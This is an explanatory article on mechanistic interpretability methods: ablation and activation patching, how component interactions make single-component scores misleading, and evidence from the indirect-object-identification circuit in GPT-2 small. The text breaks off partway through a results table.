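# Standards of evidence in mechanistic interpretability when model components interact

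## How researchers test claims about a network's internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as successful if it lets someone predict the network's behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The network's mechanisms come from training, which sets millions or billions of numerical weights, rather than from human design. Researchers can therefore see every intermediate number but have no documentation of how the network works.

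Researchers' basic experiment, similar to a lesion study in neuroscience, is to disable or replace one internal part, run the network, and measure how the output changes. A large change suggests that the part matters for the behaviour. This inference works well when parts act independently, but in language models one part's effect often depends on the state of many others. The same experiment can then make an important part seem unimportant, or attribute to one part an effect that several produce together. The dispute over what counts as good evidence in such cases involves a few technical concepts, starting with the architecture.

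### Heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A function called the softmax converts these logits into probabilities.

The computation starts by turning each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, its value after layer $i$ is

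$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP layer.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the current position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a wide bank of neurons and adding the result back to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which researchers have done much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads.

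*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, and layers pass information to each other only through it. Because layers add to the stream and don't overwrite it, information persists until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. A head in the tenth layer therefore receives a sum that includes the output of every head and MLP layer in the first nine, and it can respond directly to something from the second layer. So a change to one component changes the input of all the later ones. Information can also bypass any component that an experimenter disables.

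A component here is any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature. Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates each internal vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers disagree about which kind of component is best. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options and finds drawbacks to each. For instance, neurons are easy to enumerate, but they often don't match concepts a person would recognise.

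### A running example: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, count IOI among the field's most studied tasks. Much of the detailed evidence about interacting components comes from this one type of sentence in one small model, which is a reason for some caution about how far it generalises.

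The usual measure of behaviour on the task is the logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject across 100,000 generated sentences, with the indirect object scoring higher 99.3% of the time. A difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so 3.56 corresponds to the indirect object ("Mary") being about 35 times as probable as the subject ("John").

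Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference between the correct and wrong names more than the alternatives. It cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a signal that some name should come next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream (a normalisation step just before the output prevents exact linearity), so the components' direct contributions roughly add up. Raw probabilities lack this property because the same change in two logits can shift a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that the logit difference rises when the wrong name's logit falls, so in a run where the model already gives the wrong name the higher logit, indiscriminate damage can look like an improvement.

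### Ablation and patching

To ablate a component, researchers choose a value meant to carry no information about the task, replace the component's output with it, and let the rest of the network run as usual.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues tried it and got noisy results. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the component's average output as a built-in offset. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The choice of reference set matters a good deal. They used sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammatical information but not the fact that one name occurs twice. Averaging over indirect object identification (IOI) sentences would have preserved that fact, because every IOI sentence repeats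 a name.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the one it takes on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the main argument for this method, which is that replacing the value with zero or an average can push the network into states far from any that a real input would produce. Such states may cause behaviour that has little to do with how the intact model works, and a component's apparent importance can change with the replacement value.

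Activation patching makes the comparison between two inputs explicit. The experimenter picks a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs in some key respect. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might have Mary giving the drink, which makes "John" the right answer. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations, the values that its components take.
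2. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the saved one.
3. Record how far the logit difference moves towards the value it had on the first prompt.
4. Repeat for the next component.

Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the patched activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not mirror images, since a component can matter by one test and not by the other. (The vocabulary is loose. Noising and resample ablation are two names for the same operation, and some writers also use "activation patching" for ablation with zeros or means.)

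Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts being compared. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". This finds components that matter for answering "Rome" rather than "Paris", but misses any that represent the fact that the answer should be a city, because their values are the same on both prompts. A patching result therefore applies to a particular pair of prompts, and a different pair can give a different list of important components.

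### Circuits and three criteria for judging them

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers say produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI, in seven groups with different roles. To run a circuit $C$ on its own, they ablated every head outside it and left the MLP layers in place. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference in such a run, $F(M)$ is the average for the full model, and $F(\varnothing)$ is the average when every component under study is ablated. $M \setminus K$ is the model with the components in $K$ ablated.

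**Faithfulness** is the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured it as a difference, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where zero is ideal. They found 0.46, or 13% of the full 3.56. Later work mostly uses a ratio, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

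A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 that it does no better than the fully ablated one.

The difference and ratio forms agree about a perfect circuit but can disagree about others. Wang and colleagues also report their result as 87% of the model's performance, which matches the ratio only if $F(\varnothing)$ is zero. If it were 0.5, the same circuit would score 85%. The ratio can also exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer. The difference form counts that overshoot as error, while someone reading the ratio as "higher is better" would count it as success. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues attribute the confusion to two separate goals that share the same name: finding the components that help with a task, and finding all the components that affect it, including harmful ones. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not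 Robust* (2024) raises a more basic concern, showing that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often change the score significantly.

A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score and still be missing parts of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel, each able to produce the behaviour on its own. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism.

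**Completeness** is meant to catch this, and the word has two definitions in use. For Wang and colleagues, a circuit is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. In the imaginary model, take $C_1$ as the proposed circuit and ablate all of it. The circuit now has nothing left, while the model carries on using $C_2$, so the gap is large and the test exposes the omission.

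Marks and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, use a simpler definition. They ablate the whole circuit and compute the ratio above for what remains, with 0 as the ideal. Apart from the rescaling, this is the case of the older criterion where $K$ is the entire circuit. It requires much less computation but is also much weaker, because a circuit can pass it and still respond quite differently from the model when only some of its parts are missing. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them when testing the stronger version. When a paper calls a circuit "complete", the researchers may therefore have made one measurement or searched hard for counterexamples.

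**Minimality** asks whether the circuit contains anything it could do without. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there to deal with redundancy. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ still works. Ablate $C_2$ first, and the same component becomes indispensable. How large is "large" remains a matter of judgement; Wang and colleagues accepted anything from 1% of the full logit difference upwards.

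### When single effects do not add up

The completeness and minimality tests need sets $K$ because one-at-a-time results may not combine in any simple way. Let $E(S) = F(M) - F(M \setminus S)$ be the drop in logit difference from ablating all the components in a set $S$ in the same run, a joint ablation. The effects are additive if

$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(\{i\})$$

A joint effect is non-additive when it is larger or smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Suppose that the two parallel circuits account for a logit difference of 3. Ablating a component in either circuit alone leaves the difference unchanged, but ablating both components reduces it by 3. Now suppose that one head feeds a second, and only the second writes the answer. Ablating either head reduces the logit difference by 3, and so does ablating both, although the individual effects sum to 6.

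In real models, the effect of ablating several components together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating eleven indirect object identification (IOI) heads together in GPT-2 small lowered the model's margin for the correct name by 1.30, while the effects of ablating each head alone sum to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Since additivity holds for some sets of components, researchers need to measure whether it holds for the set they are studying.

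An intervention on one component has a non-local effect when that effect depends on, or works through, other components. Ordinary ablation and patching let every later component respond to the change, so the measured effect combines the component's direct contribution to the output with the effects of changes in later components. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these by passing the replaced value only along chosen paths. A non-local effect can still be additive. For example, a head that acts entirely through a later MLP layer has a non-local effect, but intervening on it and an unrelated head together may still produce the sum of their separate effects.

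Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which usually goes through components one at a time to find candidates, from confirmatory patching, which changes many at once to check a proposed circuit. Moving from the first to the second can go wrong because the scores of single components don't necessarily predict the effect of a set. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues describe how circuit discovery often scores each component by its importance and keeps those above a threshold. Arora and colleagues, for example, add the highest-scoring neurons until the circuit reaches a chosen size. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe that nearly every study in the field uses single-component scores to select or ablate sets. In the model with two parallel circuits, every component scores zero when ablated alone, so a ranking by those scores would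 discard the entire mechanism. A faithfulness test would then show that something was missing, but not which components to put back.

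## What a one-component test measures, mathematically

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising the same component give measurements that differ by a term that depends on the rest of the network. Their algebra explains how single-component scores can miss part of a mechanism.

The tools for one-component tests come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. In a patching experiment, the cause is the change of prompt, the mediator is the component, and the outcome is the logit difference or some other measure of behaviour. Pearl explains why the split is hard in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). An experimenter can measure a direct effect by holding every intermediate variable constant. In a nonlinear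 system, holding variables constant can't isolate the indirect effect, because the direct path remains. The experimenter can instead give the mediator the value it would have had under the other condition. This is rarely possible with patients, but activation patching does it to a network.

### Four runs and the difference between them

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, $M(a)$ the value that the component takes on the clean prompt, and $Y$ the output. The analysis needs four runs:

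- $Y(a)$, the model on the clean prompt
- $Y(a')$, the model on the corrupted prompt
- $Y(a, M(a'))$, the clean prompt with the component's corrupted value patched in (noising)
- $Y(a', M(a))$, the corrupted prompt with the component's clean value patched in (denoising)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, and denoising the pure indirect effect:

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

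Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction term:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

So noising measures $\text{PIE} + \text{INT}$, while denoising measures PIE alone. The full change in output between the two prompts also includes a pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, which comes from giving everything except the component its clean value:

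$$Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

INT can account for this entire sum. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates a protein and then works with that protein to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein alone has any effect on the disease, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers after taking the drug.

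Transformers allow a lot of interaction because every component has a bypass. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream entering the layer plus the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, it is the residual stream that runs past it. Patching a component changes its output but not its bypass, and later layers compute a nonlinear function of the sum of the two.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE "pure" because it equals the effect that travels through the component when every bypass route stays at its corrupted value. It is still an effect in a particular context, where everything else is corrupted. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" leaves the formula for INT unchanged, but NIE and PIE trade places and reverse their signs. Which of the two tests includes the interaction therefore depends on which prompt is called clean. INT is easiest to understand as the change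 in a component's effect when the rest of the network goes from corrupted to clean.

The names also differ between papers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from epidemiology and call Pearl's original natural indirect effect the pure indirect effect. A follow-up, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), keeps NIE and PIE as names for the two directions of patching. Anyone comparing "indirect effects" across papers has to check which prompt the model was running on.

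### Two toy networks

Suppose two components, $A$ and $B$, write to a residual stream that holds a single number $x$. Each writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so $x$ is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later layer converts $x$ into a logit difference.

In an OR network either component suffices, and the later layer computes $3\min(x, 1)$. In an AND network the behaviour needs both, and the later layer computes $3\max(x - 1, 0)$. For comparison, an additive network computes $1.5x$. Testing component $A$ gives these results:

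| | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, $Y(a)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted run, $Y(a')$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ noised, $Y(a, A(a'))$ | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $A$ denoised, $Y(a', A(a))$ | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| NIE | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| PIE | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| INT | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Noising misses both components of the OR network, because when either $A$ or $B$ is corrupted, the other still produces the output. Denoising misses both components of the AND network, because the output requires both, and restoring one in a corrupted run leaves the other corrupted. In the additive network the two tests agree.

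Heimersheim and Nanda described this asymmetry in 2024, without the decomposition. They link AND structures to components that depend on each other in series, such as a head that reads what an earlier head wrote, and OR structures to redundant components in parallel. They also describe a way denoising can mislead that the table doesn't show. Their imaginary circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising picks out the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising picks out only the neuron. The neuron's saved value was computed from a clean head and clean embeddings, so restoring it brings back "Prize" even though everything before it remains corrupted. A successful denoising experiment identifies a cross-section of the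 circuit, and the components upstream of it may be just as necessary.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a theory of circuit discovery on these patterns. They classify a component's incoming connections (edges) by how the component combines them. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums independent contributions. The toy networks above use rescaled versions of the OR and AND functions that they put into a one-layer transformer.

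Their main result is that noising can recover every edge of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, while denoising can recover every edge of an OR or ADDER gate but not of an AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives a simple explanation. Noising starts with every input on and turns one off, which disables an AND gate and weakens an ADDER gate but leaves an OR gate working. Denoising starts with every input off and turns one on, which is enough to activate an OR gate but not an AND gate.

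The result of a noising search on an OR gate depends on the algorithm. A greedy search removes edges one at a time and doesn't restore them. Removing the first input has no visible effect, but removing the second then does, so the search keeps whichever input it visits last. Methods that learn a mask over all edges also tend to keep one input, because the circuit needs one to be faithful and the training objective favors smaller circuits. The mask's starting values determine which one is kept. Gradient-based methods estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact, so they find neither input.

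This explains some of the disagreement between the circuits a method finds on different runs. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs differed. For indirect object identification (IOI) circuits of 1,000 edges, combining noising with denoising reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for a greedy method and about 90 for a mask-learning one.

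The gates also show that a circuit can score perfectly on either faithfulness or completeness while missing part of the mechanism, and that the missing edges differ between the two tests. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. Under the weaker, whole-circuit test of completeness that Chen and colleagues use, the smallest circuit with the best possible score contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate, since removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate.

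Their remedy is to run both searches and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They checked the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For supposed AND gates, the second removal added little damage. For OR gates, the first removal did almost nothing, and for ADDER gates, two removals did much more damage than one. The labels also fit the known roles of the IOI heads. OR gates mostly gathered inputs from heads with the same role, and AND gates from heads with different roles.

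The combined search improved completeness but not faithfulness, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes its advantage over existing methods hard to demonstrate. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search returns many more edges than the denoising search, ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND. A more basic problem is that a gate is either on or off, whereas real components overlap or depend on each other by degrees. INT measures the degree but doesn't identify the gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that heads with quite different relationships to the rest of the IOI circuit can have INT values of the same sign.

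### Why interaction depends on curvature

In the toy networks, the sign of INT appears to depend on the shape of the function. The OR function levels off, so once one component has raised the stream to 1, the other adds nothing. The AND function stays flat up to a threshold, so one component has no effect without the other. A linear function does neither, so its interaction is zero.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this into a general formula. Let $\Psi$ be the function that converts the residual stream, at the point where the component writes to it, into the output. Let $\delta_M = M(a) - M(a')$ be how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ how far its bypass moves. If $z'$ is the stream on the corrupted prompt, the four runs evaluate $\Psi$ at the corners of a parallelogram:

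$$\text{INT} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B) + \Psi(z')$$

The proof moves along one side of the parallelogram and then the other, applying the fundamental theorem of calculus each time. The first step writes NIE and PIE as integrals of the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_M$. The second writes their difference as an integral of the change in that slope along $\delta_B$. The result is

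$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here $P$ is the parallelogram, $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how $\Psi$ curves), and $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian's average over $P$. Interaction is limited by how far the component moves, how far the rest moves, and how curved the downstream function is.

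For example, suppose $z$ is a single number and $\Psi(z) = z^2$, whose second derivative is 2 everywhere. With $z' = 0$, $\delta_M = 1$ and $\delta_B = 2$, the interaction computed from the corners is $9 - 1 - 4 + 0 = 4$, which matches the formula's $1 \times 2 \times 2$. Halving both movements cuts the interaction to a quarter, from 4 to 1, whereas the effects of a linear function would halve.

INT is exactly zero if either movement is zero, or if the contributions of the component and its bypass add throughout the parallelogram. The second condition mostly holds in models that researchers compile from short programs, so those models show little interaction. Trained transformers contain softmax, normalisation layers and smooth activation functions, all of which are curved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched value from its clean to its corrupted setting in six IOI heads,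 and found that the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

The bound shows which experimental choices shrink interaction, but it is a poor way to estimate how much remains. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives a parallel result for editing a component's weights instead of overwriting its activation. For edits in two layers, the interaction between them is again a double integral of a mixed second derivative. Khemais also computes an explicit limit on the curvature of a single MLP layer with its normalisation. In five small transformers, none of 1,200 sampled measurements exceeded the limit, but the limit was about 650 to 2,400 times the largest sampled curvature. Extending it across many layers would mean multiplying such limits together, and Khemais leaves open whether the product would be useful. Measuring INT directly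 is easier. It takes the four runs for one component and one pair of prompts, and the two unpatched runs can be reused for every component.

### How far the two rankings disagree

If INT were small in practice, noising and denoising would rank components in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by patching every attention head in both directions and calculating the Spearman rank correlation between average NIE and average PIE. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

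| Task | Model | What the corrupted prompt changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names, swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The last two digits of the first year, to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | All names, to three unrelated ones | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | All names, to three unrelated ones | 0.15 |
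| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The last two digits of the first year, to 01 | 0.10 |

(In Greater-Than, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32.)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the prompts. A small edit moves both the component and its bypass only slightly, and the bound contains the product of those two movements. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the best evidence for this, because they differ only in the corrupted prompt. Comparisons between tasks are weaker evidence. Gender-bias prompts gave 0.603, well below subject-verb agreement, although the study that introduced them swapped only one pronoun. The number of edited words is evidently a rough guide to how far the activations move.

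Prompt distance can't explain the drop from 0.509 to 0.15 between two sizes of GPT-2, because the type of corruption is the same. Larger models may curve more along the relevant directions. Part of the drop may also be noise. A rank correlation counts every head equally, and a larger model probably has more heads with near-zero effects, whose order means little. The correlation is a sign that the choice of test matters, but seeing how much requires looking at the important heads themselves.

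Similar prompts are not always the better choice, because they reduce interaction partly by hiding components. When the two names swap places, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so the activations of the heads that detect repetition differ much less between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, then rank outside the top 26 under noising, whereas one of them ranks second when three unrelated names are used.

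Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt changes for exploration and wide ones for confirming a proposed circuit, because a confirmatory test should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. This is sensible, but it means that the exploratory step ranks components under the conditions where they interact least, while the confirmatory test ablates many of them at once under conditions where interaction is likely to be large.

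### Expanding a joint ablation

With several components, there is a further kind of interaction. Write $E(S)$, as before, for the effect of a joint ablation, here by patching in corrupted values. For two components, the cross-interaction is whatever the single effects leave unexplained:

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = E(\{A, B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\})$$

For a larger set $T$, the cross-interaction is what remains after subtracting every effect that smaller subsets already account for:

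$$\text{xINT}(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|}\, E(R), \qquad E(\varnothing) = 0$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that these terms, together with the single effects, add up exactly to the joint effect:

$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \text{NIE}(i) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} \text{xINT}(T)$$

INT and xINT have opposite signs in the toy networks, so they are easy to confuse. In the OR network, the joint effect is 3 and both single effects are 0, so xINT is +3, whereas INT was −3. In the AND network, the joint effect is 3 and the single effects sum to 6, so xINT is −3, whereas INT was +3. The signs differ because INT is a component's effect with the rest clean minus its effect with the rest corrupted, while xINT is its effect with the partner ablated minus its effect with the partner intact. In a two-component network, these are the same subtraction in opposite orders.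 In a real model, the two values needn't be opposites, because INT involves the whole bypass and xINT involves one chosen partner.

The Greater-Than task is a real example. Earlier researchers had described the first few MLP layers of GPT-2 small as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. Such serial dependence should make cross-interactions negative, as in the AND network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for MLP 0 paired with each of the next three layers, but a positive value for MLPs 1 and 2. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the measure of behaviour by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This indicates that the two layers partly compensate for each other, which the chain description leaves out. The sign was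 the same under both mean and resample ablation.

Testing every pair of components can still miss an effect. Suppose any one of three components suffices for a logit difference of 3. Ablating any one or two of them has no effect, so the single-component and pairwise terms are all zero. The only nonzero term is the three-way term, which equals 3.

The expansion has one term for each non-empty subset of components, so $n$ components give $2^n - 1$ terms: $n$ single effects, $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise terms and $2^n - 1 - n - n(n-1)/2$ terms of higher order. Ten heads give 10 single effects, 45 pairwise terms and 968 higher-order terms. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) covers all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads, including the one that ablates nothing. Doing the same for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations. Many of the terms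 may be negligible, but this does not follow from the theorem.

A faithfulness score also includes these terms, because it is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit at once. That single run gives the sum of the terms but doesn't show how to divide it among the components.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

One response is to remove INT and rank components by PIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this on the IOI circuit, and the ranking missed most of the heads that detect the repeated name, because those heads work only in combination with others. Denoising has the same problem in the AND network. They argue that only a search over combinations of components is guaranteed to control for interaction, which is infeasible for all but small models.

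They also think that removing it would discard useful information. Here they follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which contrasts two diseases where an exposure does harm through the damage it causes. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. This effect is all interaction. High radiation exposure damages the gonads permanently and causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so its effect is all pure indirect effect. The difference matters when deciding whether removing the cause will still help.

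A large positive INT with a PIE near zero suggests that a component matters only when other components are also contributing. A negative INT suggests that its contribution overlaps with theirs. If INT is large in either direction, the component's rank may change with the prompts. Large cross-interactions are a sign that ranking single components will miss mechanisms that only a joint ablation can reveal.

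It is less certain how much these numbers reveal about mechanisms. The signs made sense for IOI partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by ablating groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that when a function is spread thinly over many components, each INT value mixes several relationships and becomes hard to interpret. Their follow-up, *Slaying the Hydra*, describes individual NIE scores as systematically distorted by interactions and instead scores components by their effects within sampled sets.

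## Joint ablations in the best-studied circuit

Indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small is one of the few tasks for which the researchers who found the circuit ablated groups of heads as well as single heads. Others have since repeated and extended those ablations with different prompts and replacement values. Together, these studies show how much single-head results can mislead and how well findings agree across studies.

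### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They replaced each head's output in turn with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, and held every other head at its original value. Only the MLP layers and the normalisation could change in response, so the result was close to the head's direct effect on the output. Patching L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then looked for the earlier heads that influence where the first three attend, and repeated this step until they had seven groups of heads.

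| Group | Heads | Role in "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Signal the repetition by another route, using the previous token heads' record |
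| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names and write against them |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Affect the output directly once the name movers are gone |

The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through one of these heads' weights, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also list checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they skipped for lack of time.

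They also tested a prediction that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. With that sentence added, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" had no such effect.

Parts of the circuit are close to additive. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues patched in versions with either signal altered and found that the logit difference was roughly $2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$, where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one. The average error of this approximation was 7% of the normal logit difference.

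### What happened when they ablated the name movers

Ablating all three heads identified as copying "Mary" to the output lowered the logit difference by only 5%, when it should have ruined the model's performance. Wang and colleagues then used path patching in the ablated model and found other heads with sizeable direct effects. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and exceeded a threshold of 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

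Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10). Two attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends more to "John", and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues picked the eight for the size of their effect after the ablation, not for an increase in that effect.

The MLP layers show a similar pattern. Ablating any single layer after the first left the model able to do the task, but ablating all of those later layers together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. The published circuit contains only attention heads, so it doesn't explain this result.

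Joint ablations also exposed gaps in the circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets of heads or whole groups, the circuit and the full model responded alike. But a greedy search, which added heads to the removed set one by one, found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. One such set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, a combination with no obvious interpretation.

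A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model on faithfulness, while the 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46. Group ablations easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse circuit.

### The re-analysis on 1,000 prompt pairs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in both directions, pairing each IOI sentence with one that used the same template but three unrelated names. In the table, PIE is a head's effect under denoising, NIE is its effect under noising, and INT is NIE minus PIE. Ranks run from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful).

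| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
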